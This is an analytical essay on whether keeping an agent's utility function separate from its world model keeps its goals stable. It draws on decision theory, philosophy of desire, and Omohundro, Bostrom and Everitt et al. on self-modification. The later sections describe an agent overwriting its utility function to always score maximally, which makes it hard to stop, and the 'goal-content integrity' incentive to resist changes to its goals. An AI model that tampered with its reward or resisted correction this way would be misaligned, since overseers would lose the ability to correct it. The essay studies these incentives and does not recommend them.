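# Fixed utility functions and modelled values: whether separating goals from the world model keeps an agent's goals stable

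## Goals, beliefs and the representation of another agent's values

In decision theory, an agent is anything that chooses among actions based on what it believes and what it wants. These are usually modelled separately. A world model represents how things are and predicts what each action would lead to, while a utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. When there are other agents around, much of what happens to an agent depends on what they do, and they mostly do what they think will get them what they want. To predict them well, the agent's world model has to represent their values. Could those values become part of the agent's own goals, and would a separate utility function prevent this?

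### Expected utility

The two parts meet in one formula. For each action *a* open to the agent,

EU(a) = Σ P(s|a) U(s)

Here *s* is a possible outcome, and Σ means summing over all possible outcomes. P(s|a) is the probability of *s* if the agent does *a*, and it comes from the world model. U(s) is the utility of *s*. The sum, EU(a), is the action's expected utility, which is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The agent takes the action with the highest expected utility.

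The essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* gives the example of someone deciding whether to give penicillin to a sister who has pneumonia. Her living has utility 1 and her dying has utility 0. She lives with probability 0.9 if she gets the drug and 0.3 if she doesn't, so these are also the expected utilities of giving and withholding it. If her sibling comes to believe that penicillin is what makes people ill, and the two probabilities swap, the expected utilities swap too. The sibling will then fight to keep the drug away from her, even though the utility function has not changed.

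Saving the sister is a terminal goal (sometimes called a "final goal"), which the agent pursues for its own sake. Giving her penicillin is an instrumental goal, which the agent pursues as a means. English uses "want" for both, which is one reason people confuse them. In the formula, U contains only terminal goals. Instrumental goals follow from P, given U, and last only as long as the beliefs behind them.

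### Paperclips and stamps

Suppose agent A values only paperclips, so that U(s) is the number of paperclips in *s*, and person B values only stamps. A can spend the day bending wire, which yields 100 paperclips for certain, or delivering a box of stamps to B, who owns a wire mill. B will send back wire for 200 paperclips if B cares about stamps, and nothing otherwise.

At first A knows little about B and assigns a probability of 0.4 to B caring about stamps. Delivering the box then has an expected utility of 0.4 × 200 + 0.6 × 0 = 80, so A stays at home bending wire. A then studies B, builds a fully detailed model of B, and raises the probability to 0.95. Delivering the box now has an expected utility of 190, so A sets off with the stamps.

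Seen from outside, an agent has modelled a stamp lover and then started handing out stamps. It would be natural to think that A had caught B's taste. But look at where the change took place. Write *m* for a hypothesis about what B values, and assume that A's errands do not alter B's tastes. The probability in the formula then breaks up as

P(s|a) = Σ P(m) P(s|a, m)

where the sum runs over the hypotheses. "B values stamps" is one of these. It has a weight, P(m), it affects what A expects to happen, and it goes no further, because U counts paperclips and has no place for *m*. B's values are present in A's design as a fact about B.

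A well-developed formal version of this arrangement starts from the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model of an agent that acts over time without seeing the whole state of its environment. An ordinary POMDP can represent other agents only as noise in the environment. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011) enlarges the state, so that each "interactive state" consists of a physical state and a model of the other agent. That model may include the other agent's beliefs and its reward function (the POMDP's counterpart of U). The first agent is uncertain about both parts of this state and updates its beliefs as evidence comes in. Its own reward function is a separate element of the definition.

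Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi also show why an agent would model another agent explicitly. In their example, the agent faces two doors, one hiding a prize and the other a tiger, and can listen for growls before choosing. If another agent is also opening doors, the tiger may have moved between one growl and the next. An agent that treats this as noise gains less from listening and can never learn anything about the other agent. They find that explicit models of the other agent do at least as well as treating its actions as noise, and usually better, but require much more computation.

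### Six relations between A and B

"A wants B to have the stamps" could describe several different situations. In one of them, A has adopted B's values, but some cases that look like this are actually one of the others.

To predict B, A needs only probabilities for B's actions. A crude predictor can do this without modelling what B wants. For example, one of the simple models that Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi mention treats the other agent as drawing its actions from a fixed but unknown distribution. To simulate B, A runs B's decision procedure with B's beliefs and utilities and reads off the choice. The simulation gives higher scores to outcomes with more stamps, and its output is a forecast ("B will buy the album"). In the design described so far, A selects its own action using U and ignores the scores inside the simulation. The idea of A adopting B's values probably looks most plausible in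 this case because those scores are computed inside A.

When A carries the box of stamps to the mill, it is helping B as a means of getting wire, and it stops helping when the wire stops. Bargaining is similar, except that A delivers the stamps in return for B's promise to send wire, which B would not have made otherwise. A still ranks the possible results by paperclips. But Bostrom (2012) points out in *The Superintelligent Will* that a partner may refuse to deal with an agent it cannot trust. The agent may then have reason to make honouring its commitments one of its final goals and to let others check that it has done so. A bargain of that kind changes U by adding promise-keeping, but it does not make stamps a final goal unless the terms require that too.

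A cares about B's satisfaction from the start if U already contained, before A met B, a term that rises when B gets what B wants. The theory allows this, since preferences need not be selfish, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains. The entry cites Amartya Sen's suggestion that representing a person's psychology requires three rankings: one for narrow self-interest, one for self-interest broadened by sympathy, and one for commitments that may go against both. An agent with such a term in U will give B stamps even when it expects no wire in return. It can use a detailed model of B to choose which present to buy, but its concern for B was already in U.

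A adopts B's values when modelling them changes A's own preferences to be more like B's. If B wants more stamps in the world, A would then want more stamps too, and would keep wanting them even if B switched to coins or died. An agent that merely cared about B would stop wanting them, so asking about such cases is a quick way to tell adoption from caring.

People do seem to undergo changes this deep, though perhaps not by this route. Bostrom gives the example of someone who decides to have a child and expects to come to value the child for its own sake, though they may not even like children much when they decide. The standard theory of rational choice can't account for this, because it takes an agent's fundamental preferences as given and attributes every change of preference between options to new information. *A model of non-informational preference change* (2011) relaxes this assumption.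 It represents alternatives as points in a space of many dimensions, only some of which matter to the agent's motivation, and preferences can change when a different set of dimensions comes to matter. Adoption could be described in these terms. A knows how many paperclips and stamps each outcome contains but at first cares only about the paperclips, and adoption would be the change by which the stamps begin to matter to it.

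### A test for adoption

The errand to the mill shows that a change in A's behaviour is poor evidence that A has adopted B's values. A better test is whether A's ranking of fully described outcomes moves toward B's because A modelled B.

The outcomes have to be fully described because the value of anything less depends on belief. Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out, has an equation for this. If a prospect *p* can come true in several ways p₁, p₂ and so on, its desirability is

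Des(p) = Σ Des(pᵢ) P(pᵢ|p)

"B has the box of stamps" is a prospect of this kind, since it can come true whether wire for 200 paperclips arrives afterwards or nothing does. As A learned about B, the prospect's desirability for A rose from 80 to 190, overtaking that of a day spent bending wire. A's ranking of the complete outcomes did not change: 200 paperclips, then 100, then none. Anyone who tested A only on the partly described prospect would have wrongly reported that A had adopted B's values.

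Leonard Savage's theory, the best-known rival to Jeffrey's, needs outcomes that are specific in every respect that matters to their evaluation. The entry's example is a choice between cocoa and lemonade for the weekend. If lemonade is better on a hot day, "I drink lemonade" is not yet an outcome, but "I drink lemonade in hot weather" may be. How specific an outcome must be therefore depends on the agent, and the weather belongs in the description only if it affects how good the drink is for that agent.

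The test compares rankings because utilities have no absolute size. Multiplying every utility by four and adding one gives numbers that represent the same preferences. There is also no common scale between persons, so it makes no sense to ask whether A's number for a stamp has moved closer to B's. However, the order of outcomes alone is not enough, because preferences can change while that order stays the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on expected utility shows this with an umbrella example. Suppose the chance of rain is 0.6, and the utilities are 10 for walking dry with free hands, 5 for walking dry with an umbrella, and 0 for getting wet. Taking the umbrella then has the higher expected utility, 5 against 4. If the utilities change to 8, 4 and 2, the order is the same, but leaving the umbrella at home now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4. "Ranking" in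 the test should therefore cover gambles between complete outcomes at stated odds, as well as the outcomes themselves.

The word "because" excludes accidents. If a fault in A's memory replaced paperclips with stamps in U, A would end up with B's values, but not because it had modelled B.

Whether B's own attitudes are part of the outcome is an important open question, and both answers are defensible. In an interactive POMDP, an agent may have preferences over models of other agents as well as over physical states, although *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) notes that usually only the physical state matters. The test therefore has two versions, one in which a complete outcome includes what B wants, and one in which it includes only the paperclips, the stamps and who holds them.

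The choice of description matters for an agent C whose goal is "whatever B wants", but not for A, which ranks outcomes by paperclips under either description. Suppose C gives utility 1 to outcomes in which B has what B wants and 0 to the rest. B will end up with either stamps or coins, and C does not yet know which B prefers.

If the description of an outcome includes what B wants, there are four possible outcomes. The two in which B wants stamps and gets stamps, or wants coins and gets coins, have utility 1, and the two mismatches have utility 0. Learning about B tells C which of these outcomes it can reach, but it never changes their utilities, so their ranking stays the same.

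If the outcomes leave out what B wants, there are only two, "B has stamps" and "B has coins". While C thinks B is equally likely to prefer either, each outcome is worth 0.5 to C, so C is indifferent. Once C's model of B implies that B is 95 per cent likely to prefer stamps, stamps are worth 0.95 and coins 0.05. Modelling B has changed C's ranking to match B's.

| Agent | B's wants included in the outcome | B's wants left out |
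|---|---|---|
| A, which values only paperclips | no change | no change |
| C, which values whatever B wants | no change | moves toward B's ranking |
| A, if it came to value stamps for their own sake | moves toward B's ranking | moves toward B's ranking |

The version that includes B's wants follows the theory more closely. C's evaluation depends on what B wants, so by Savage's standard "B has stamps" is not a complete outcome for C. It is a partly described prospect, like A's box of stamps, and its value to C changes with C's beliefs for the same reason. By this standard, C had the same goal throughout and learned what that goal required, rather than adopting a new one.

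The other version can still be useful. People affected by C may care less about the form of its utility function than about what C will fill the world with, which now depends on B. A designer who thought of C's goal as fixed and expected its effects to be fixed too would be surprised. When the two versions give different results, it is probably best to report both and say which description of the outcomes each version used.

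A's goals stay the same in both versions of the example, but the separation of U from P may not be the only reason. The example also assumes that nobody, including A, rewrites U, that "paperclip" keeps its meaning as A learns, that U is written down at the start, and that B has no influence on A's predictions. The second assumption is a significant one. *Values*, a wiki page on agent foundations (the theory of what goal-directed systems are and how they work), points out that an agent must in practice specify its values in terms of its world model, which changes as the agent learns. The third assumption fails if a trained system has to learn how to evaluate outcomes. The question is whether keeping an agent's goals in a fixed utility function, apart from its world model, prevents the agent from adopting the values it represents in that model, and how much of this protection remains when the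 assumptions fail.

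## Why modelling another's values should leave a separate utility function unchanged

The argument that A will keep its own goals, however well it comes to know B, has four premises.

1. A's choices depend only on its world model, P, and its utility function, U.
2. Learning changes P and nothing else.
3. B's values appear in A as facts about B, and so belong to P.
4. U keeps its meaning as P changes.

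It follows that learning what B values can change the means A uses but not the ends it pursues. Each premise rules out a different way for B's values to influence what A pursues. Without premise 1, B's values might affect A's actions without going through U. Without premise 2, studying B might change U along with P. Premise 3 puts B's values in P from the start. Premise 4 is needed because the numbers in U could stay the same while the things they apply to changed, for instance if A's idea of what counts as a paperclip shifted as it learned more.

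### Stamps for wire

Suppose A can make 10 paperclips alone, or can offer B stamps in exchange for wire. If B accepts, the wire yields 30 paperclips, and if B refuses, A ends the day with none. At first A puts the chance of acceptance at 0.2, so the offer is worth 0.2 × 30 = 6 paperclips and A works alone. Once A understands B, it puts the chance at 0.9. The offer is now worth 27 paperclips, so A makes it. (A would have switched as soon as the probability passed one third, where the offer is worth 10.)

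From then on A gathers stamps. It may find out which issues B lacks, and it may pass up a few paperclips at home to go to a stamp fair in town. But if no trading remains and A has to choose between ending up with 12 paperclips and no stamps or 11 paperclips and 1,000 stamps, it takes the 12 paperclips, as it would have before it heard of B.

When A learns evidence E about B, Bayesian updating (the standard rule for revising probabilities) replaces each P(s|a) in the expected utility formula with P(s|a, E), the probability of *s* given both the action and the evidence, and leaves every U(s) unchanged. In *Desire-as-belief revisited*, Bradley and List (2008) note that on the standard picture an agent's desire for a fully specified possible world does not depend on its beliefs.

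### How people model each other

People often understand each other through empathy, which may be why it seems natural that understanding someone would mean coming to share some of what they want. In *Sympathetic Minds* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, describes empathy as a method of prediction. A brain is too complex for anyone to work out a theory of it from scratch, as people did with gravity. But because people's brains are much alike, a person can put their own brain into a state similar to someone else's and see what it does next. Yudkowsky connects this with mirror neurons, which are active both when an animal performs an action and when it observes the same action. Researchers have recorded these neurons directly in primates.

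Sympathy, in Yudkowsky's sense, adds to this by making people smile when someone else smiles and hurt when they hurt, so that another person's state works as a reward or punishment for the observer. He suggests that natural selection added sympathy because it was a small change to mirroring machinery that already existed, whereas a more abstract desire for relatives to get what they want would have needed a definition of "wanting". A mother who winces when her child winces will help the child in many situations, and the same urge would have helped people to keep allies. Yudkowsky stresses that sympathy works by making the observer feel what the other feels and seek similar states, not through a term in a utility function for what the other mind desires.

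If he is right, human beings violate premise 2. Watching B's delight at a rare stamp changes what a human observer expects B to do, and it also makes B's delight rewarding to the observer. Sometimes the observer only comes to care about B, but they could also adopt B's value. For example, someone who came to love opera through their partner, and still goes every month after the divorce, has adopted a value.

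An expected utility maximizer would not have to make its predictions this way. A computer can run a separate model of B, using different algorithms if those suit B better, without mixing the model's data with its own state. B's mind is then a "hypothesis like any other hypothesis, just a little bigger". Yudkowsky imagines a paperclip maximizer that has to deal with people because it is too weak to get everything it wants without them. It predicts how they will react and does whatever will make them well disposed to it, which might include displaying a smile. To such an agent, a person is like a machine that produces coins if its levers are pulled in the right order and perhaps fires a bullet if they are not. The agent could still be a trading partner, and might keep treaties for fear of reprisals.

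The evolutionary part of this is fairly speculative, but the argument about machines does not depend on it. The argument requires only that an agent can predict a mind without sharing its feelings, which seems right, at least in principle. A given machine might not do this. If it used the same components to predict B and to evaluate its own prospects, it might be closer to the human case than to the paperclip maximizer.

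### Can a belief move an agent by itself?

David Hume held that beliefs cannot motivate action without a desire. In *Desire as belief* (1988, reprinted 1999), David Lewis defends a modern version of this view, on which people are disposed to do what they believe will serve their desires. Without desires, nothing would move them to do one thing rather than another. His sequel, *Desire as belief II* (1996), allows for degrees of belief and desire, which brings Hume's view very close to premise 1.

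Lewis imagines your department choosing between two job candidates. Neiss is your old friend, affable and fair-minded, and Meane is the opposite but slightly better at philosophy. You vote for Meane, against all your inclinations, because you believe it would be good for Meane to get the job. This looks like a belief overruling desire. Lewis replies that some desires are warm, like the desire to have Neiss as a colleague, and others are cold, like the desire to hire the best candidate, and that cold desires can move people too. All of A's preferences could be cold, since the expected utility formula doesn't require A to feel enthusiasm for paperclips.

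Neil Sinhababu, another defender of Hume, holds that reasoning can change a desire only if a desire is already among its premises. A's interest in stamps fits this principle, because A derives that interest from a desire for paperclips and a belief about B. But the principle only restricts reasoning. People wince when a friend winces without reasoning their way to it, and Sinhababu could be right even if they constantly absorb desires from one another in the same way. Premise 2 requires the stronger claim that A has no process other than reasoning by which learning about B could affect U.

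Bostrom uses Hume to support his "orthogonality thesis", the claim that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit on what its final goals can be. One objection is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would acquire beliefs that necessarily motivate it. If Hume is right, no belief can motivate an agent without a desire.

Motivational internalists disagree, because they think judging something to be good is necessarily connected to being motivated to pursue it. Hájek and Pettit (2004) list several versions of this view in *Desire Beyond Belief*. On the strictest, it is logically impossible to have the belief without the desire. On others, the desire follows if the agent is rational, or if it fully understands what it believes. An internalist could therefore object that if A models B in enough detail, A will grasp what is good about stamps, not just that B likes them, and will then want stamps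 whatever value U assigns to them.

Bostrom replies that even if beliefs can motivate, an agent might have a standing desire strong enough to override them. An agent might also be highly intelligent without acquiring those beliefs. It might also be possible to build a system so alien that nothing in it corresponds to human beliefs and desires. Even if some moral facts motivate anyone who fully comprehends them, an agent could be extremely good at prediction and planning but lack the faculty needed to comprehend them fully. Bostrom borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains except those that fall on a Tuesday, so he always chooses agony on a Tuesday over mild pain on any other day. Parfit considers this preference irrational, but Bostrom points out that the man could still be excellent at getting what he wants.

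These replies defend the orthogonality thesis, but not all of them defend the stability of A's goals. Suppose A acquires some of B's desire for stamps, but its stronger desire for paperclips overrides it. A would still fill the world with paperclips, so Bostrom's thesis would hold. But A would now prefer 12 paperclips and 1,000 stamps to 12 paperclips and no stamps. It was indifferent between them before, so its goals would have changed.

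A more direct reply is that "B values stamps" is a belief about B, like "B is left-handed", and not an evaluative belief. Internalism is about A's own judgement that stamps are good, and A's model of B contains that judgement only as B's. The internalist would have to add that nobody can predict B really well without coming to agree with B. This might be partly true of humans, if they predict each other by empathy, but people also predict rivals and criminals whose values they reject. If the internalist insists that an agent unmoved by stamps has not *fully* grasped their value, A doesn't need to grasp it fully in this sense, provided that its forecasts of B are just as accurate.

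### Lewis's proof

Lewis tried to show that one form of the opposing view actually conflicts with rational learning. Write p° (pronounced "p halo") for the claim that *p* would be good, and let Des(p), as before, be how desirable *p* is to the agent, on a scale from 0 to 1. Lewis ignores degrees of goodness. The "Desire as Belief" thesis is that for a rational agent and any *p*,

Des(p) = P(p°)

If a rational agent desired something exactly as strongly as it believed that thing to be good, evidence about what is good would change its desires without relying on a prior desire. Premise 2 would then look much less secure, because an agent that considered B a good judge of value might come to want stamps just by learning that B wants them.

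Lewis's 1988 proof used some rather sophisticated algebra, which he later described as "needlessly complicated". The 1996 version is shorter. It assumes that learning that *p* is true does not change how desirable *p* is, which is known as invariance. Suppose that an agent satisfies the thesis and then learns *p*. By Bayesian updating, its probability for p° becomes P(p°|p), and if the thesis still holds, this is now the desirability of *p*. By invariance, the desirability has not changed, so it is also equal to the old value, P(p°). Therefore

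P(p°|p) = P(p°)

This means that *p* and p° are probabilistically independent, so learning that something is true does not change how likely the agent thinks it is to be good. But further learning does not generally preserve this independence.

For example, let *p* be "Meane gets the job". Suppose you give *p* and p° a probability of 0.5 each and treat them as independent, so each of the four combinations of truth and falsity has a probability of 0.25. A reliable colleague then tells you that at least one of the two claims is true. This rules out the combination in which both are false and raises the probability of each of the other three to 1/3. Since p° is true in two of them, P(p°) has risen to 2/3. But p° is true in only one of the two combinations in which Meane gets the job, so P(p°|p) is still 1/2, when it should equal P(p°).

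The thesis and Bayesian updating can't both be kept, and Lewis thought we should give up the thesis. Saying that desire only roughly matches belief, or is proportional to it, doesn't help. As Hájek and Pettit note, the two probabilities can differ greatly, and either can be the larger. If your colleague had told you that the two claims were not *both* true, P(p°) would have been 1/3 and P(p°|p) would have been zero.

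### Replies to Lewis

The philosopher Huw Price (1989), in *Defending desire-as-belief*, proposed a small change to the thesis. The desirability of *p* should be the probability that *p* is good given that *p* is true:

Des(p) = P(p°|p)

In the example this is 1/2 before and after the colleague speaks, and learning *p* does not change it either, so the proof does not apply. Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, reconstructs Lewis's answer. Lewis held that Price's formula amounts to Des(p) = P(G|p), where G is the claim that something objectively good happens. He did not try to refute the formula, but he thought it was the wrong form of anti-Humeanism because it makes all rational agents desire the same ultimate good. The opponent he had in mind allows rational agents with the same evidence to want different things. Campbell thinks Price could resist this objection by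 letting each agent have its own version of G.

A Price-style agent has a fixed utility function, because P(G|p) is the expected utility of *p* for an agent that assigns 1 to every outcome in which G is true and 0 to every other. Learning changes only its estimate of which actions lead to G. Meeting B could still change its behaviour a great deal. If it took B's tastes as evidence about what is good, it might start to favour stamps, much like agent C, whose goal was whatever B wants. But it would be revising its view of how to achieve a goal it already had, so premise 2 would still be true of it.

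Campbell also attacks the proof. He argues that if the thesis is true, P(p°) must equal the probability that a good state of affairs obtains, given *p*. Learning *p* cannot change a probability that is already conditional on *p*, so p° must be independent of *p*. On this view, the example with four combinations is mistaken because it treats *p* and p° as logically unrelated. Campbell admits that Lewis could appeal to one of his earlier results, which is meant to show that no claim's probability can always match a conditional probability in this way. But that would be a different argument, and the earlier result is controversial.

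Hájek and Pettit accept the proof but think it has a loophole. As they read the thesis, p° is the same claim for every agent in every state of mind. If p° could vary with the agent's beliefs or values, it might change in just the way needed to keep belief and desire matched. Lewis foresaw this and thought it was too easy, since almost any degree of desire will match the probability of some claim. Hájek and Pettit respond that several serious ethical theories let p° vary. On the subjectivist theory discussed by G. E. Moore, for instance, someone who calls a thing good is stating that they approve of it, so what the sentence means depends on who says it.

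This might not give B's values any more influence over A. If B's statement "stamps are good" means that B approves of stamps, A can agree that it is true and still not want any. A's desires would follow A's beliefs about what A approves of. Hájek and Pettit suggest that people who assume they have similar minds can treat a difference in attitudes as a sign that one of them has made a mistake. Such people would have a reason to reconsider their tastes after learning about someone else's. But a paperclip maximizer has no obvious reason to think its mind is similar to a stamp collector's.

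Other critics target invariance. Bradley and List divide each possible world into non-evaluative and evaluative facts, and show that Desire as Belief and invariance are consistent as long as the agent treats the two kinds of fact as independent. Learning non-evaluative facts then has no effect on the agent's beliefs about what is good. "B collects stamps" is presumably a non-evaluative fact. So an agent like this could desire things exactly as much as it believed them to be good, and learn everything about B's hobby without desiring stamps any more than before. If an agent does see a correlation between the two kinds of fact, Bradley and List think it should give up invariance, since it is no surprise that evaluations change when the evidence bears on value.

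Stefánsson and Bradley (2016), in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, go further and argue that invariance contradicts the decision theory Lewis was using. In Richard Jeffrey's theory, the desirability of *p* can be read as how welcome the news of *p* would be. As the agent becomes more certain of *p*, there is less news in it, and its desirability approaches that of a tautology, which is no news at all. So desirability generally changes with belief. The simple thesis still fails, because Stefánsson and Bradley refute versions with only two levels of goodness without assuming invariance. They defend a version with many levels, in which the content of claims about value can vary. They also point out that a follower of Hume could accept such a thesis, since it describes how a rational agent's beliefs and desires should line up but leaves open whether the beliefs produce the desires.

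Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, had already recommended to both sides a similar view, that a rational person desires things in proportion to their expected goodness. Nissan-Rozen (2015), in *A triviality result for the "desire by necessity" thesis*, also challenges this view, arguing that it and three other reasonable conditions can hold together only in trivial cases.

Much of this is still in dispute, so it would be unwise to rest premise 2 on Lewis's proof, and the premise does not need it. For A to adopt B's taste by this route, learning about B would have to change A's beliefs about what is good, and those beliefs would have to change A's ranking of complete outcomes. A's design lacks the second connection, because U depends only on the number of paperclips, not on what A believes to be good. This is enough to protect A even if other rational agents could have such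 a connection.

### Where the premises could fail

The more serious worry is that real agents may not satisfy the premises. Premise 2 could fail in at least two ways. An agent that can modify itself might learn something about B that makes rewriting U look worthwhile, perhaps as part of a bargain. And if an agent has to learn how to evaluate outcomes, the experience that improves its predictions may also change its evaluations. Premise 3 is doubtful when the model of B is so detailed that it is in effect a running process with some influence over the predictions A relies on. Premise 4 fails if "paperclip" comes to refer to something else as the world model changes, or if A's goal comes to refer to B's values.

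## Goal-content integrity: judging a change of goals by the current goals

Suppose now that A is a program with access to its own code, and that U is a file it can overwrite. From studying B, A has a good description of B's utility function, which it could paste into the file in place of its own. A has to decide whether to do this before the change takes place, while it still cares only about paperclips. The best-known argument that agents will protect their goals is based on this point. Bostrom calls the incentive to protect them "goal-content integrity".

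### Why A would protect its goals

The argument goes back to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who predicts in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that almost all self-improving systems will try to protect their utility functions from modification. He calls this a "drive", meaning a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it. Bostrom finds the word misleading because it suggests a psychological urge. People have good reason to file their tax returns, but nobody would normally call that a drive.

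A cares how many paperclips there will be in the future. That number depends partly on what A does later, which depends on the goals it has then. If A comes to want stamps instead, it will make fewer paperclips. A can foresee this and can prevent the change, so it has a reason to do so, much as it has a reason to keep its wire from rusting.

The argument works only if A cares about the future. An agent that valued only the paperclips existing at this moment would lose nothing if its later self preferred stamps. The step from later goals to later actions applies the expected utility formula to a future A, so it holds for any agent that the formula describes.

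New goals can serve the old ones better or worse, depending on what they are. In his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro imagines an agent that loves books until a malicious arsonist gives it the goal of burning them. It then works directly against its old goal. Smaller changes can also harm the old goals. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro describes a chess robot that resists when someone tries to make it value checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. A change of goals sometimes serves the old goals better, for example by persuading a rival to make peace, but Omohundro thinks such cases are rare.

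To foresee the effects of a change, A needs a world model that includes A itself. Omohundro expects powerful systems to develop one. Rewriting its own code may affect everything a system does afterwards, so it has good reason to study how it works before changing anything. It also has reason to state its goals explicitly, because a revision could accidentally alter goals that its designers left implicit in a complicated algorithm.

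Bostrom limits the argument to final goals, since A gains nothing by keeping an instrumental interest in stamps once stamps no longer help it get wire. He also thinks goal-content integrity is in a sense more fundamental than survival, especially for software that can copy itself and move between machines. By its own standards, A loses little if its hardware is scrapped while a copy keeps bending wire, but it loses nearly everything if it survives with the final goal of collecting stamps instead.

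People seem more relaxed about their values changing. Bostrom suggests that this is often because they do not know precisely what those values are. The argument doesn't require A to have any special attachment to its goals. U counts only paperclips, so being a paperclip maximizer has no value in itself for A. If a factory without A in it would make more paperclips, A would hand over its wire and switch itself off.

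### An agent that chooses its next utility function

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalize this argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and find that it holds for only some agents.

In their model, the agent takes an action at each time step and receives a percept, which is the information it gets back from the environment. The actions and percepts so far make up the history. The agent's beliefs, which play the role of P, give the probability of each percept after a given history and action. The agent's utility function at step *t*, written uₜ, assigns each history a number from 0 to 1. The agent gives less weight to later utility, multiplying it by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 for each step of delay.

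In most models of this kind, an agent's actions affect only its environment. Everitt and colleagues give each action a second part, which selects the utility function uₜ₊₁ that the agent will have at the next step. The agent can keep its current function by selecting it again. Its later self then does whatever is best according to the selected function.

The agent can make any available change at any step without penalty. This exaggerates what a real agent could do, but it makes a proof of stability more useful. If an agent with this much freedom would not damage its goals, one with less freedom has fewer opportunities to do so.

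Everitt and colleagues also consider agents that select their next policy, the complete rule for what to do after each possible history. Ordinary learning does not count as self-modification here, because a single policy can prescribe one action before A has met B and another afterwards. A could therefore study B for years without modifying itself in this sense.

In the model, utility does not depend on modifications, so if the agent avoids one, it does so because of what would happen in the world. The alternative of adding a penalty for self-modification to the utility function could discourage useful modifications, such as one that lets the agent compute the same answers faster, and it may be hard to write a penalty that exempts only those.

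### Three ways to judge the change

Once an agent's goals can vary from step to step, "maximize expected utility" becomes ambiguous. The agent could judge a future step by the goals it has now or by those it will have then. It also needs some prediction of how its later self will act. Everitt and colleagues define three value functions (here, formulas for scoring an action), which settle these matters differently:

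Hedonistic: Q = E[uₜ₊₁ + γV(π)]

Ignorant: Q = E[uₜ + γV(π)]

Realistic: Q = E[uₜ + γV(πₜ₊₁)]

Q is the action's score, and E is the average over possible percepts, weighted by their probabilities. V is the score of everything that follows, which the agent calculates by applying the same formula again. The policy in brackets is the one the agent expects will choose its later actions. This is either its present policy, π, or the policy it will have after the modification, πₜ₊₁.

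The hedonistic agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have at that step, so it aims to satisfy its later selves, whatever their goals are. The ignorant agent judges the whole future by its current utility function but predicts that it will keep following its current policy even if it modifies itself. Designers typically produce this kind of agent when they assume that an agent's actions can never affect the agent. The realistic agent also judges the whole future by its current utility function, but it predicts that its later self will act on whatever goals it has then.

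To show the difference, Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent that plays chess by typing moves such as "Knight F3". It receives a description of the board and a reward between 0 and 1 that depends on whether its move was legal and whether either side has just won. Its initial utility function equals the latest reward. The designers want it to look for good moves, but the text interface has a bug. The agent can type a certain command to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1.

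A hedonistic agent types the command. Theorem 14 generalises this: a policy of always installing the constant function is optimal for a hedonistic agent, whatever the agent does in the world. The proof only needs the fact that utility never exceeds 1. The best possible total is therefore

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

and the constant function is certain to achieve it. With γ at 0.9, for example, the total is 10. To get 10 without modifying itself, the agent would have to receive the full reward at every step. Once it has typed the command, it has no reason to play good chess. It might care only about surviving to enjoy its score, which could make it hard to stop, or it might not mind if someone switched it off.

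An ignorant agent might or might not type the command. By Theorem 15, two policies that differ only in one self-modification have the same ignorant value. The agent expects its present policy to choose its later moves in either case, so it predicts the same games and rewards. It also judges them by the same utility function, so the two totals must be equal. The agent has no reason to damage itself or to avoid doing so, and it could easily damage itself by accident.

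A realistic agent does not use the command. It predicts that a later self satisfied with any move would win fewer games, and it judges that outcome by its current utility function. By Theorem 16, if the agent's first policy is optimal by the realistic formula, every policy it later adopts will choose actions that are just as good by the original utility function.

The proof proceeds one step at a time. Suppose the agent has acted optimally so far and is considering a new policy that would do worse than the original after some possible percept. The new policy can't do better after any other percept, because the original is optimal. Since the model gives every percept a probability above zero, installing the new policy has a strictly lower expected utility than keeping the original, and an agent that is acting optimally will not install it. The agent's policy at the next step must therefore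 be optimal too, and the same reasoning applies to the step after that.

Everitt and colleagues admit that it is "nearly tautological" that realistic agents perform well by their original goals, since the realistic formula measures expected performance by those goals. Still, the comparison shows how much an agent can lose with a slightly different formula. It also has some practical relevance to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to obtain reward. Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent built to optimise its instantaneous utility at every step will have an incentive to modify itself, as the hedonistic agent does.

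### Should A install B's values?

A can now keep its own utility function or install B's. Suppose A rates a future from 0 to 1 by how close it comes to the largest number of paperclips A could ever have made, and B rates futures the same way by stamps.

If A keeps its goals, it expects a future worth 0.3 by its current utility function, because wire is scarce. If A installs B's utility function, it will collect many stamps, because stamps are plentiful. That future is worth 0.9 by B's utility function but only 0.05 by A's current one, because A will make only a few paperclips.

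The figure of 0.9 depends on A collecting stamps after the switch, so the calculation for the hedonistic agent uses a variant that foresees how its later self will act. Everitt and colleagues note that Theorem 14 also holds for this variant.

| Version of A | Score for keeping its goals | Score for installing B's | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.3 | 0.9 | installs B's |
| Ignorant | 0.3 | 0.3 | indifferent |
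| Realistic | 0.3 | 0.05 | keeps its own |

The ignorant agent knows what it wants, but it scores both options at 0.3 because it wrongly expects to keep making paperclips after the switch.

All three versions of A keep their utility function in a separate file, and all may have the same excellent model of B. So separating goals from the world model is not enough to stop an agent from adopting values it has modelled. A must also judge the change by its current utility function and predict that its later actions will follow the new one.

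The hedonistic agent, A, passes the earlier test for adoption. After the switch, it ranks complete outcomes as B does, and its ranking changed because it modelled B. But A switched because a stamp collector would be easier to satisfy, not because it was persuaded that stamps are worth having. If the constant function from the chess example were also available, it would score 1, and A would choose that instead.

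The hedonistic agent's choice also depends on the arbitrary scale of B's utilities. We could divide them all by four without changing the preferences they represent. The score for switching would then be 0.225, and the hedonistic agent would keep its own goals. The realistic agent doesn't have this problem, because it compares two futures on a single scale. If we divide 0.3 and 0.05 by four, the first is still larger.

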